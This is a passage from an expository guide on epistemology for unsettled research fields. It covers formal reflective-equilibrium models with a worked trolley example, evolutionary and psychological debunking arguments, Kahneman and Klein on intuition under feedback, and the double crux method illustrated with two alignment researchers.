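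These aims often conflict, since a person can usually fit more judgments by adding principles. The achievement function combines them:

Z(C, T | C₀) = αA·A(C, T) + αS·S(T) + αF·F(C | C₀)

The three weights, αA, αS and αF, add up to 1 and express how much each aim matters.

The person begins with C₀ and chooses the theory that gives the highest Z for those commitments. Keeping that theory, they choose the commitments that give the highest Z. They alternate between these two steps until they reach a fixed point, where neither step changes anything. If several options tie for best, they keep their current one if it is among them, and otherwise pick one at random. They always reach a fixed point because every change raises Z, so they never return to an earlier state, and there are only finitely many states.

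Because the person adjusts only one side at a time, they can reach a fixed point that is not the best state available. Beisbart and colleagues call a state a "full" reflective equilibrium only if no other combination of commitments and theory scores higher and the commitments are exactly the content of the theory.

### A worked example

Ana has three judgments about killing one person to save five:

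- A judge must not have an innocent person executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
- A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- A bystander must not push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path to save five workmen.

These judgments do not contradict each other outright, but it is hard to see why the trolley should be an exception. Ana considers two principles that cannot both be true, though both could be false. The first, the ban, is that nobody may kill one person to save five. It fits her judgments about the judge and the bridge but contradicts her judgment about the trolley. The second, the permission, is that anyone may kill one person to save five. It fits only her judgment about the trolley.

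The three judgments, the ban and the weights (0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness) come from *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023). Adding the permission brings the list to five sentences, so n = 5.

If Ana adopts the ban, she incurs a penalty of 1 for the trolley. The ban's content also includes the ban itself and the denial of the permission. She has no view on either yet, so each adds 0.3, for a total of 1.6.

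A = 1 − (1.6 / 5)² = 0.898

Z = 0.55 × 0.898 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.944

She could also do without either principle and adopt her three judgments as a theory with three principles. The scores are:

| Theory | Penalty | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ban | 1.6 | 0.898 | 1 | 1 | 0.944 |
| The permission | 2.6 | 0.730 | 1 | 1 | 0.851 |
| Her three judgments | 0.6 | 0.986 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.936 |

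Ana adopts the ban, which scores slightly higher than her own list of judgments. She then accepts the ban as a commitment, along with everything it implies about the judge and the bridge, but still has to decide about the trolley. Z is 0.978 if she still holds that the bystander may divert it, 0.994 if she takes no view, and 0.996 if she decides that the bystander may not divert it. She chooses the highest score and changes her mind. Her theory now implies all her commitments and nothing else, no further step improves the score, and she has reached a full equilibrium.

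With different weights, Ana would have reached a different position. If the weights were 0.55 for account, 0.05 for systematicity and 0.40 for faithfulness, she would keep all three judgments and reject both principles. This position is also a full equilibrium, with a score of 0.992 against 0.984 for the ban.

If the weights are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, she again keeps her three judgments, with a score of 0.984, although the ban and its implications would score 0.996. She gets stuck because she could reach the higher score only by changing her theory and commitments at the same time. People who change their minds one belief at a time can presumably get stuck in the same way.

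Beisbart and colleagues do not say which weights are right. They argue that many disputes about the method have been premature because the weights are unsettled. For instance, critics call the method too conservative, but how conservative it is depends on how much weight a person gives to faithfulness.

The example also shows that the model cannot add principles to its fixed list of sentences, so somebody has to think of them first. Suppose somebody suggests to Ana that people may redirect an existing danger but may not create a new one. This principle implies all three of her judgments. If it had been on the list, she would have adopted it, scored 1 and given up nothing. She would not have had to take a side, as she did in the calculation, because the principle distinguishes the trolley case from the other two. Researchers who are about to give up a strong judgment for the sake of a neat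 theory should therefore spend some time looking for a principle they have missed.

### How often people would reach the same equilibrium

Beisbart and colleagues ran the model from 500 random sets of starting commitments on a topic of seven sentences. In 95% of the runs the fixed point was also the highest-scoring state, and 75% of those states were full equilibria. When they varied the weights at random instead, using four starting positions, the figures fell to 88% and 65%.

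In a much larger study, Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments, each on a topic of seven sentences, and tried two random starting positions for each set. About 52% of the 26,000 starting positions led to at least one full equilibrium. The figure is favourable because he had searched for weights that would produce full equilibria.

Of the starting positions that led to a full equilibrium, about 77% led to only one. From the rest, a person could reach different full equilibria depending on how they broke ties. Pairs of people converged much less often. In 2,444 pairs, each person's starting position led to exactly one full equilibrium, but the two people reached the same one in only 648 of these pairs, or about 27%.

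People's positions can move closer together without fully agreeing. Freivogel called two positions compatible if a person could hold both without contradiction. Only 7% of the pairs were compatible at the start, compared with 31% at the end. Part of this rise has little to do with agreement, because many of the random starting positions contradicted themselves, which made them incompatible with everything, and the process removes such contradictions. When compared sentence by sentence, the paired positions became only slightly more similar. Of the pairs that started out compatible, 17% ended up incompatible.

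Freivogel also tested the charge that anybody can justify anything by this method. For 30 of the topics, he tried all 2,186 possible starting positions. In the median topic, 870 of them led to full equilibria, only 22 of which were distinct. The method therefore eliminates most combinations of views, but not individual claims, since in all 30 topics every sentence was true in some equilibrium and false in another.

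Freivogel attributes most of the convergence to systematicity, since few theories are both simple and rich in consequences. The more weight he gave this aim, the more pairs ended up compatible. So the simulated people agree more partly because they all favor simple theories. Their agreement would be encouraging if the truth about their subject were simple, but in a young field nobody knows whether it is.

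The simulations leave out subject matter, differences in how firmly people hold their commitments, and discussion between people. Real topics are also far larger. Freivogel mentions that Tanja Rechnitzer's attempt to justify a precautionary principle by this method involved more than a hundred elements. If a person can accept, reject or have no view on each of a hundred sentences, there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible positions, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. No one could search them all, and Freivogel expects more ties and more divergence on topics of that size.

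### Several equilibria may be equally good

Even one person's starting judgments may lead to more than one equilibrium. In an example from Beisbart and colleagues, a person starts with five judgments. One principle implies three of them, contradicts another, and neither implies nor contradicts the last. A rival principle has the same numbers but implies a different three. Each principle leads to a full equilibrium, the two score the same, and the model selects between them at random. Rawls had already allowed that there might be more than one equilibrium, and some critics concluded that the method makes justification a matter of personal taste.

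Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, reply that the critics expect too much of any account of justification. Two people with different evidence can each be justified in holding conflicting beliefs, even though at most one of them is right. Physicists have several solutions to the measurement problem in quantum mechanics, which is how a measurement comes to have a single definite result. Each solution does better than its rivals by some standards and worse by others. Beisbart and Brun think it would be odd to respond by looking for a new theory of justification.

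This is a good defence of the method as an account of what it takes to be justified, but it is less useful to someone who has to decide what to do. For example, a patient whose two doctors recommend opposite treatments, each with impeccable reasons, still has to choose one.

Other models suggest that groups face the same difficulty. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) guaranteed that every member of a simulated community reached an equilibrium, but found it surprisingly hard to get the community to settle on a few equilibria. In another of their models, which Brun and colleagues describe, people hear how others have judged a case and use those verdicts as precedents, especially to break ties. The more people communicated, the more likely the group was to converge on one principle. But people who follow precedents can also converge on a mistake,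 so this kind of agreement is weak evidence that the principle is true.

### Bad starting judgments may survive

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone who judges, calmly and confidently, that people are morally required to kill at random. The judgment seems to meet Rawls's conditions, so the person can start from it, and nothing guarantees that the process will lead them to reject it. Richard Brandt had made a similar complaint in 1985, writing that the method seemed to be little more than "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices".

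One response is to start with a stricter filter that admits only judgments that already have some justification. Most defenders of the method reject this because they want to work out what counts as a justification during the process. Filters can also remove judgments worth keeping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person with far-right commitments who feels a faint, unconfident sympathy for equality. If they discard every judgment they are unsure of, they lose the ones that might have changed their mind. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* goes further than most and argues that the method works better without even Rawls's mild filter.

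Beisbart and Brun rely on revision during the process instead. They argue that the method needs no special class of intuitions as its input. A person's starting commitments may come from memory, perception or an earlier theory, but should not include any intuition the person has already concluded is false, however strongly it persists. Background theories about these sources then help the person decide which commitments to trust, so the process can take account of doubts about where a judgment came from. Some people will still never reach an equilibrium, and Beisbart and Brun point out that the method then justifies none of those people's beliefs.

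How well this works depends on what else the person believes. In 1980, Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett objected that some people accept the gambler's fallacy, like a roulette player who thinks red is due, and would also accept a rule that endorses it. Their inferences and rule would be in equilibrium but still wrong. Beisbart and Brun answer that a person who is justified in accepting probability theory has the means to discover the mistake. Gamblers today have those means because mathematicians worked out the relevant theory centuries ago. But in preparadigmatic fields, where researchers depend most on their starting judgments, the background theories are often as uncertain as the judgments they would have to correct, so mistaken judgments are most likely to survive.

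### Coherence and truth

Stich later argued that even the wide version cannot stop people from ending up with a "quite daffy inferential rule". His point applies to any method that rewards coherence, since a novel can be coherent without being true. In the worked example, suppose Ben starts with the judgments that the judge may have the innocent person executed, that the bystander may divert the trolley and that the bystander may push the man. The permission implies all three, so Ben adopts it, gives up nothing and scores 1, the highest score possible, while Ana scored 0.996. Ben scores higher because his initial judgments fit together better, which isn't evidence that he is right and Ana is wrong.

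Beisbart and Brun reply, following Goodman and Catherine Elgin, that coherence can strengthen credibility but cannot create it. Some commitments in the final state must therefore have at least some credibility that does not come from fitting with the others.

Likelihood ratios show why this matters. Suppose a theory implies five judgments, and people are twice as likely to make each judgment if the theory is true as if it is false. If the judgments are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 2⁵ = 32, so five weak pieces of evidence together provide strong evidence. If people would be equally likely to make each judgment either way, the combined ratio is 1⁵ = 1, and the fit is no evidence for the theory. The fit is also little evidence if all five judgments come from one teacher, since they are then hardly independent. Beisbart and Brun leave it to theories of perception, memory, intuition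 and so on to explain which commitments have credibility of their own. They also assume, without proof, that coherence can raise weak credibility enough to justify a belief.

They also reply that the method aims at understanding a subject through a theory, and that truth is only one of several goals involved in understanding. A moral principle that people can actually apply may be worth having even if it is slightly inaccurate. Inaccuracy is harder to accept for researchers who want to know whether a bridge will stand or a drug is safe. Folke Tersman, another defender of the method, keeps truth as the aim, so he must explain why a preference for simple theories should lead people towards it.

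A field can also make progress without reaching equilibrium, as Franklin's followers did when they kept his theory of electricity despite a known counterexample. Under the formal model, they should have kept adjusting until nothing conflicted, but they did better by leaving the counterexample unresolved. In the 2025 collection, Ben Martin similarly argues that logicians can reasonably accept a theory that conflicts with some of their judgments without revising either.

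### When two researchers start from opposite judgments

At first, Ana and Ben disagreed about the judge and the bridge but agreed that the bystander may divert the trolley. Each then followed the method correctly and reached a full equilibrium. Ben kept his judgment about the trolley, but Ana gave hers up for the sake of the ban, so they now disagree about all three cases. The simulations suggest that people more often move slightly closer together than further apart, but two researchers cannot rely on the method to bring them closer.

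Scanlon advises people in this position to retrace how they came to differ and ask, at each step, whether one of them made a worse decision. Ana would find that she chose the ban over her three judgments by 0.944 to 0.936. Ben might point out that such a narrow margin is a poor reason to give up a judgment they shared. Real researchers have no such scores, but they can ask each other which judgments they gave up, what they got in return and how close the decision was. One of them may then notice a principle that the other never considered, or find that they differ only in how much they value simplicity.

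Tersman proposes something more radical in the 2025 collection. If Ana learns that someone as capable and well informed as she is rejects one of her judgments, he thinks she should no longer treat it as a considered judgment or use it as a starting point. Ana and Ben would then both set aside their judgments about the judge and the bridge and keep only the one about the trolley. With Freivogel's weights, both would conclude that the bystander may divert the trolley and that the ban is false, and neither would have a view on anything else. They would agree only because they had stopped answering the questions that divided them. Tersman accepts that starting from fewer judgments makes it more likely that several equilibria will be equally good. In a field where capable people disagree about almost everything, there would be hardly any judgments left to start from.

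The method can therefore show Ana and Ben whether their own views are consistent, what each judgment commits them to, and what they would lose by giving it up. If they share a background theory that counts against one person's judgments, the method can also give that person a reason to revise them. But if each has a coherent view and they find no fault in each other's reasoning, they need evidence from outside both views. That evidence might bear directly on the disputed cases, or on how far either of them should trust their initial judgments.

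## Discounting an intuition because of where it came from (debunking arguments)

An intuition's history can show how far to trust it. Someone who learns that they formed a belief by tossing a coin should drop it, because the coin would have landed the same way whether or not the belief was true. A debunking argument extends this reasoning to less obvious causes, such as upbringing, self-interest or natural selection. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form:

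- Causal premise: some process explains why a person believes a claim.
- Epistemic premise: that process does not track the truth of such claims.
- Conclusion: the person is not justified in believing the claim.

Roughly, a process tracks the truth if different facts would tend to make it produce a different belief. In an example from *When and Why People Deem Explanations "Debunking"*, someone believes that sunlight is extremely dangerous, then learns that they have caught a virus that makes its hosts believe this. The virus would have caused the same belief no matter how safe sunlight was.

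Many explanations of a belief give no reason to doubt it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, describes someone who believes a friend's baby is a boy because they remember his name is Owen. The memory explains the belief and is also a good reason for it. Finding an irrelevant cause somewhere in a belief's history is also not enough to debunk it. Kahane points out that with more musical talent, Einstein might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity. This doesn't count against relativity, because Einstein also had good reasons to believe it. The causal premise requires that the irrelevant cause exclude causes that track the truth.

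It would likewise be absurd to dismiss Karl Marx's views on alienation because they may have come from a painful skin disease, as one medical hypothesis holds. Marx gave reasons that readers can examine. But when a researcher can only say that a claim seems obvious, others have no reasons to examine, so the origin of the intuition matters more.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) argues against realism by appealing to the origins of human values. Realism is the view that some things are good or right independently of anyone's evaluative attitudes, including those people would have after reflection.

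Street's first premise is that natural selection has strongly influenced what humans value. Across cultures, people tend to judge that they owe more to their own children than to strangers and that they should return a kindness. Creatures with the opposite judgments would have left fewer descendants. Selection indirectly influenced the judgments people express in words by shaping basic tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response. Chimpanzees seem to share these tendencies. If humans had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, human morality would probably be very different.

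Realists must then say whether these evolutionary pressures have any relation to the truth about value. If they have none, Street argues, our situation is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Our evaluative judgments could be true by luck, but most are probably wrong, which Street finds implausible. A realist might answer that people have corrected their values through centuries of reflection. Street replies that people can test evaluative judgments only against other evaluative judgments, and if evolution distorted most of them, the ones used as tests are probably distorted too. This objection applies directly to reflective equilibrium, which Street takes to be the only method available in ethics.

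If realists say yes, they need to explain the relation, and they might propose that our ancestors survived partly because they could recognise what was truly valuable. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a rival. On the rival account, judging that one should return favours made our ancestors return them, and this helped them whether or not the judgment was true. The judgment worked like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface. Street prefers this account because it is clearer, doesn't need to assume independent truths about value, and better explains why people make these judgments rather than others. Artiga (2015) defends the realists' hypothesis in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* and argues that the three main objections to it fail.

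Street concludes that realism is false, not that people should abandon their values. If value depends on our attitudes, there is no independent truth for evolution to have led those attitudes away from. Richard Joyce starts from a similar evolutionary history but concludes that our moral beliefs are unjustified, although we may have practical reasons to keep them as useful fictions. So the history alone doesn't determine what to give up. Debunking is simpler when both sides agree that there is an independent fact, as they usually do about how a machine will behave.

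### Greene on the trolley and the footbridge

Joshua Greene's *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008) argues more narrowly against deontology, the approach to ethics that emphasises rights and duties and often forbids an act even when it would have the best results. Like Ana in the previous section, most people start out judging that a bystander may divert the trolley but may not push a stranger off the bridge. Greene looked for a psychological cause of these judgments, whereas philosophers have usually looked for a principle that justifies both.

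Greene hypothesizes that the thought of pushing someone to their death sets off a strong emotional alarm, while the thought of hitting a switch does not. Close-range violence is much older than abstract reasoning, so humans plausibly evolved a response that restrained such violence. When nothing triggers the alarm, people are freer to weigh harms and benefits. Greene argues that deontological philosophers are largely inventing justifications for what the alarm has already made them feel.

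People can do this without noticing. Greene describes an experiment in which people chose among several pairs of pantyhose and explained their choices by citing the knit or sheerness. The pairs were identical, and people had favoured those on the right.

A deontologist might say that pushing the stranger is wrong because it uses a person as a means, whereas the death on the side track is only a side effect. Greene cites a case that Judith Jarvis Thomson devised to test this. The side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley will still kill the five unless the person on the loop stops it. Most people still accept diverting the trolley, although doing so uses that person as a means.

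If Greene is right, Ana put too much weight on her judgment about the bridge, and this made the ban on killing one person to save five look better than it was.

But the psychology does not by itself show that the footbridge judgment is mistaken. Peter Singer, who uses Greene's work to defend utilitarianism, says it makes no moral difference that someone was killed in a way that was possible a million years ago, but that is itself a moral judgment. Someone who thinks it matters whether a killer lays hands on the victim could accept all of Greene's findings and conclude that the alarm detects something important. The philosopher Selim Berker has raised a similar objection.

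Greene later gave a more general reason for distrust. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2013), he compared the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Gut reactions are the automatic settings, which are efficient but inflexible, and conscious reasoning is the manual mode, which is slower but can handle new situations. Greene's 2014 article of the same name argues that understanding moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism. Part of the argument is that people should rely more on conscious reasoning when a problem is unfamiliar. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, criticises the notion of unfamiliarity that this advice depends on. The notion is hard to apply to cases such as pushing someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, because few people have encountered a runaway trolley but pushing someone from a height is a long-familiar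 kind of violence.

### What debunking does to a credence

Likelihood ratios show how much a successful debunking argument should change someone's mind. Suppose Eva has no view on a claim, so her odds are 1:1. Two colleagues she respects equally disagree about it, with Cara having the intuition that it is true and Dan that it is false.

Eva thinks Dan would have a 0.6 probability of judging the claim false if it is false, and 0.2 if it is true. His intuition is three times as probable if the claim is false, so it has a likelihood ratio of 3 against the claim, or 1/3 for it. She gives Cara's intuition a ratio of 3 for the claim. If the two are independent given the truth or falsity of the claim, they cancel:

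1:1 × 3 × 1/3 = 1:1

Eva then learns that Dan's teachers drilled this opinion into all their students, and that he would have had the same intuition whatever the facts. Its probability is now the same whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio is 1:

1:1 × 3 × 1 = 3:1

Eva's credence rises from 50% to 75%. All the support for the claim comes from Cara, and none comes from debunking Dan's intuition. If Eva had heard only from Dan, her credence would have fallen to 25%, and debunking his intuition would only have returned it to 50%. As Kahane says, debunking arguments are "purely negative". They can show that somebody lacks a justification for a belief, but not that the belief is false.

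A debunking argument usually weakens the evidence from an intuition without eliminating it. Suppose Eva thinks there is only a 50% chance that Dan's training would have produced his intuition regardless of the facts. The probability of his intuition is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the claim is false, and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is true. The likelihood ratio for the claim is 0.6 / 0.8 = 3/4, so Dan's intuition still counts slightly against it.

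| What Eva debunks | Cara's ratio | Dan's ratio | Odds for the claim | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither intuition | 3 | 1/3 | 1:1 | 50% |
| Dan's, partly | 3 | 3/4 | 9:4 | 69% |
| Dan's, fully | 3 | 1 | 3:1 | 75% |
| Cara's, fully | 1 | 1/3 | 1:3 | 25% |
| Both, fully | 1 | 1 | 1:1 | 50% |

A known bias can also make an intuition stronger evidence when the intuition goes against the bias. Suppose an engineer's bonus depends on a product being safe, and the product still strikes the engineer as dangerous. The bonus makes this impression less likely either way, but especially if the product is safe. If the probability of the impression is 0.3 when the product is dangerous and 0.02 when it is safe, the likelihood ratio is 15 in favor of danger.

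Selection can also produce agreement within a field. Most philosophers would refuse to enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its users a lifetime of pleasant illusions, and they treat their refusal as a decisive objection to the view that only pleasure matters. Kahane reports Tim Mulgan's observation that many undergraduates are unconvinced by this objection, and that few of those students become professional philosophers. In any small field, people who find its founding idea unconvincing may leave early or never join, so agreement among those who remain is weaker evidence than it looks.

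### How far the argument spreads

A debunking argument often applies to more beliefs than its author wants to discount. Greene suggests that people neglect distant children in need because our ancestors could not interact with anyone so far away, and he finds the neglect uncomfortable to defend given this explanation. Kahane replies that evolution also explains why people care about anyone at all, so an egoist could use the same argument against helping the child next door.

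Singer thinks that impartial concern for everyone is not vulnerable to this kind of debunking because natural selection would not have favoured it. Kahane responds with the example of a man who devotes his life to counting the blades of grass in his own yard, and is told that his yard is nothing special and he should count all the grass in the world. If counting the first lawn was pointless, counting the rest is pointless too. Likewise, if evolution discredits concern for one's family, extending that concern to strangers does not make it credible.

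Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and impartiality*, raises a similar objection against de Lazari-Radek and Singer, who use evolution to discount moral views that favour oneself or one's family. Kahane argues that if their argument works, they must also give up the conviction that suffering is bad, and that if they can defend that conviction, their argument against partiality fails.

The argument may even apply to its own premises. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out a common response to Street, that an argument against realism about reasons for action would work equally well against realism about reasons for belief. Debunkers need reasons for belief, since they claim that people have a reason to stop trusting certain judgments. The principle that we should distrust beliefs whose causes don't track the truth is also an abstract philosophical claim, and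 it is hard to see how its truth could have caused anyone to believe it.

Katia Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* (2014) argues that anyone who tries to debunk all our moral beliefs at once faces a dilemma. The debunker may demand a good reason to think these beliefs are reliable that doesn't assume any of them. Nobody can meet that demand, but nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without relying on the senses either, so the argument becomes general scepticism, and evolution plays no special role in it. Alternatively, the debunker may offer a good reason to think our moral beliefs are mistaken. That requires some idea of what is actually right or wrong, and the debunker has already set all such ideas aside. To use Street's analogy, a sailor who has no idea where Bermuda is cannot tell whether the wind has blown the boat off course.

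Street could reply that, with so many possible moral truths, evolution would have had to be very lucky to hit the right ones. Vavova's argument suggests the response that this assumes the moral truth could be almost anything, which most people would reject on moral grounds. The exchange is unresolved, but it shows that narrow debunking arguments are safer than sweeping ones because they leave enough beliefs in place to check the suspect one.

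Kahneman and Klein describe a puzzle in which such a check is easy. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, and about half the students tested at leading American universities gave that answer. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents. The arithmetic shows that the intuition is wrong and doesn't depend on that intuition. Researchers in an unsettled field seldom have such a reliable check, but they can still avoid arguments that would discredit every belief they might use as one.

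### When the cause and the truth are linked

A cause can produce mostly true beliefs without responding to the truth. For example, a falling barometer is a useful guide to storms even though neither causes the other, because low air pressure causes both.

David Enoch proposed a link of this kind in 2010 as a reply to Street. Enoch assumes that survival is generally good. Natural selection favoured judgments that helped our ancestors survive, so if he is right, these judgments tend to support something good. Many of them are therefore true, although selection never responded to goodness as such. Philosophers call this a third-factor explanation because a third fact, that survival is good, connects the cause of the judgments with their truth.

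In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) argues that if a claim such as "pleasure is usually good" is true, our evolved liking for pleasure has led us to many true judgments. If the claim is false, we are probably mostly wrong about value, and realists should accept that. Skarsaune concludes that Street's dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had about moral knowledge.

An obvious objection is that these replies assume judgments the debunker has called into question, since evolution would have made us believe that survival and pleasure are good whether or not they are. Defenders can answer, as Vavova's argument suggests, that we also have to use our senses to explain why we trust them. How convincing this answer is depends on how many beliefs are in dispute. It is reasonable to rely on some moral beliefs while checking others, but much less reasonable to rely on the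 belief being checked.

Third factors are easier to find outside ethics. Suppose a security engineer fears that a new system will fail, and somebody dismisses the fear on the grounds that security engineers always expect failure. The engineer's training may well have caused the fear, but it also included many systems that did fail. If the new system resembles them, the fear is evidence that it will fail too. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* makes the related point that an evolutionary account of moral beliefs may be misleading if it leaves out people's reasons, just as an account of why competent mathematicians believe their theorems would be misleading if it left out their grasp of the mathematics.

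### Debunking both sides

Two people who disagree can usually debunk each other's views. The philosopher Hilary Putnam kept his political opinions even though his colleague Robert Nozick disagreed, partly because he thought Nozick was biased. Nozick could have explained Putnam's opinions in the same way. In a dispute about whether a technology is safe, a critic can say that the optimists earn their living from it and that the pessimists have built their reputations on warnings. Both explanations may be correct, which would leave Eva back at 50% with no new evidence about the claim.

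If only one of two conflicting intuitions has a debunking explanation, this may be because nobody has looked for one for the other. People have more motive to investigate the origins of opinions they reject, and plausible stories about origins are easy to invent. Kahane calls the historical explanations offered by Nietzsche and Singer "at best sketchy speculations". Evolutionary debunkers do not need every detail to be right, since any realistic evolutionary history might support their argument, but a claim about one colleague's motives does depend on the details.

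A fair debunking attempt explains the origins of both intuitions with equal care, as the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes tries to do for the dispute over whether advanced AI will pursue goals ruthlessly. If each intuition turns out to be reliable in its own range of cases, the explanation can help dissolve the conflict. It can also discredit both intuitions.

### Intuitions formed without feedback

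Researchers can often judge an intuition by the conditions in which it developed, without speculating about motives. Kahneman and Klein came from opposing camps but agreed on which conditions make an intuition trustworthy. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually considered only one plan and found it good enough. Kahneman had studied errors in judgment, beginning with his own. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. He kept feeling sure even after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless.

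Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about many things but mostly agreed. They concluded that people develop skilled intuition only when observable cues are reliably related to what happens next, and only through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Burning buildings usually show signs before they collapse, and a fire commander can learn to recognise these signs. Share prices already reflect most public information, which leaves a trader few cues to learn. When Philip Tetlock studied long-range political forecasts, experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this result to the task, because they think such forecasting is impossible.

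Feedback can also mislead. In one story, an early twentieth-century physician often had a hunch that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients and so infected them, which made his predictions look accurate. A research group can create a milder version of this problem if it uses the intuition it is testing to choose its experiments and interpret the results.

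Kahneman and Klein write that an intuition can be valid only by luck unless the person has had a chance to learn the patterns of a regular environment. Their evidence concerns professional judgments about particular cases, so it does not apply to every kind of intuition. For example, nobody needs years of feedback to see that a square cannot have five sides. The evidence does apply to intuitions about how a complicated system will behave, including many about future AI.

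If feedback is scarce, a researcher should keep the likelihood ratio of such an intuition close to 1, however strong it feels. Kahneman and Klein note that people's confidence often depends on the consistency of their information rather than its quality. Someone who has spent years making their views fit together may therefore become more certain without becoming more reliable. But scarce feedback usually affects both sides. If Cara's ratio falls from 3 to 1.2 and Dan's from 1/3 to 1/1.2, their intuitions still cancel. Eva has no new reason to side with either, but she should now let even modest evidence from elsewhere outweigh both.

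Experts may also have good feedback on one part of a question and none on another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise. A financial analyst may be skilled at judging whether a company's products will sell but have no skill at judging whether its shares are cheap. Similarly, someone who has trained many AI models may have reliable intuitions about the next training run but not about systems that work quite differently. Experts have trouble noticing where their skill ends because both kinds of judgment feel the same. Colleagues can help by asking about the last few times a similar intuition turned out to be right or wrong.

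### A checklist for one's own side

Suppose a researcher wants to discount a colleague's optimism about a training method because the colleague works for the company that sells it. Before doing so, the researcher should take these steps:

1. **Find evidence for the causal story.** The colleague's job is a fact, but its effect on the colleague's opinion is a guess. If the colleague was equally optimistic before joining the company, the guess is probably wrong.
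2. **Ask for reasons.** If the colleague has an argument, the researcher should assess it on its merits.
3. **Look for a link with the truth.** The same job may have given the colleague access to years of unpublished test results.
4. **Reverse the opinion.** If an employee of the same company were pessimistic about the method, would the researcher discount that too? If not, the researcher may be objecting to the opinion rather than to its cause.
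5. **Let the colleague explain the researcher's intuition.** The colleague will probably think of causes that the researcher has missed, such as a teacher, a funder or a circle of friends who all agree.
6. **Use one standard for both.** The researcher should estimate how probable each intuition would be if the claim were true and if it were false, and change both likelihood ratios before working out a new credence.
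7. **Check what else would have to go.** If the argument would discredit everyone who has ever been paid to study the method, it probably also discredits the people whose results the researcher relies on.

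## Finding the belief on which a disagreement turns (double crux)

Two people can argue for hours about points that would not change either person's mind, while neither mentions the belief that really divides them. Double crux is a method for looking for that belief together. A belief is a crux for someone if giving it up would change their mind about the claim in dispute. A belief that the two people disagree about and that is a crux for both is also called a double crux.

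Double crux comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. Duncan Sabien, then an instructor there, described it in *Double Crux — A Strategy for Mutual Understanding* (2017) and again in CFAR's handbook. Sabien observes that people who want to win an argument have a motive to hide how their beliefs fit together. They may hide their real reason in a list of eleven, so their opponent has to guess which one matters. Since each person knows their own beliefs best, they would save effort by telling each other which arguments could change their minds. For this to work, both must care more about the answer than about winning, accept that they may be wrong, and believe that the question has an answer.

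### The five steps

The handbook chapter, Sabien's *Double Crux*, sets out five steps. Suppose Fay and Gus lead a small group of alignment researchers.

Fay and Gus begin by finding a disagreement. Fay thinks interpretability, the study of how a trained model works internally, is the most promising route to safe AI, and Gus thinks it is a distraction. They don't need to hold opposite beliefs; it would be enough if one had a credence of 0.6 in a claim and the other 0.9.

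Next they operationalise the disagreement, which means restating it as something that could be observed or decided. Sabien recommends using specific cases and actions, because it is easier to discuss whether someone should have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday than whether they should be more outgoing. Fay and Gus ask whether their group should spend the next six months studying the internals of a small model or testing the behaviour of a large one. This step ends some disputes, because the two people discover that they meant different things. It can also reveal a disagreement that shared wording had hidden. Sabien retells a story about CIA analysts in the 1950s who all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, then turned out to mean probabilities anywhere from 20% to 80%.

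In the third step they look for cruxes, first separately, so that neither influences the other's list. Fay's plan to study the small model depends on her beliefs that large models contain the same mechanisms and that the group is skilled enough to find them. Gus opposes the plan because he thinks the mechanisms will not carry over to large models and because other groups already do this work. When they compare lists, Gus agrees that the group is skilled enough, so they can set that aside. Fay would go ahead whatever other groups were doing, so that point is a crux only for Gus. The remaining question is whether the mechanisms carry over.

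In the fourth step, which Sabien calls "resonate", each person imagines that the other is right about the proposed crux and checks whether they would change their mind. Fay pictures a year in which nothing carried over. She hesitates, because studying the small model would also train new staff, but decides that they would learn as much from testing the large one. Gus pictures everything carrying over and finds that he would support the plan, even if other groups were doing something similar.

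Fay and Gus then repeat the process, because "carry over" is still vague. Another group has published a mechanism it found in a small model. Fay expects the same mechanism to appear in a larger model of the same family, and Gus does not. Both think they could use the result to predict what will happen with other mechanisms, and a colleague can check within a week whether the larger model has this one.

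By Sabien's standard, Fay and Gus have succeeded before the colleague starts work, because they agree on the same if-then statements. If the mechanism turns up in the larger model, the group should study the small one, and if it doesn't, the group should test the larger one. In Sabien's own example, two people still disagree about whether uniforms prevent bullying, but they agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent it and should not have them otherwise.

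That standard is demanding, because anyone certain of both if-then statements must have the same credence in the plan as in the mechanism's turning up, since one is true exactly when the other is. Fay would probably have some reservations about making six months' work depend on one mechanism.

### Strict cruxes and strong considerations

Gregory Lewis, who had worked in public health, argued in 2017 that most of the beliefs people call cruxes are nothing of the kind. Let B be the disputed claim and C the proposed crux. If C is strictly a crux, B is false whenever C is false. B can then be true only in cases where C is also true, so a consistent person's credences must satisfy

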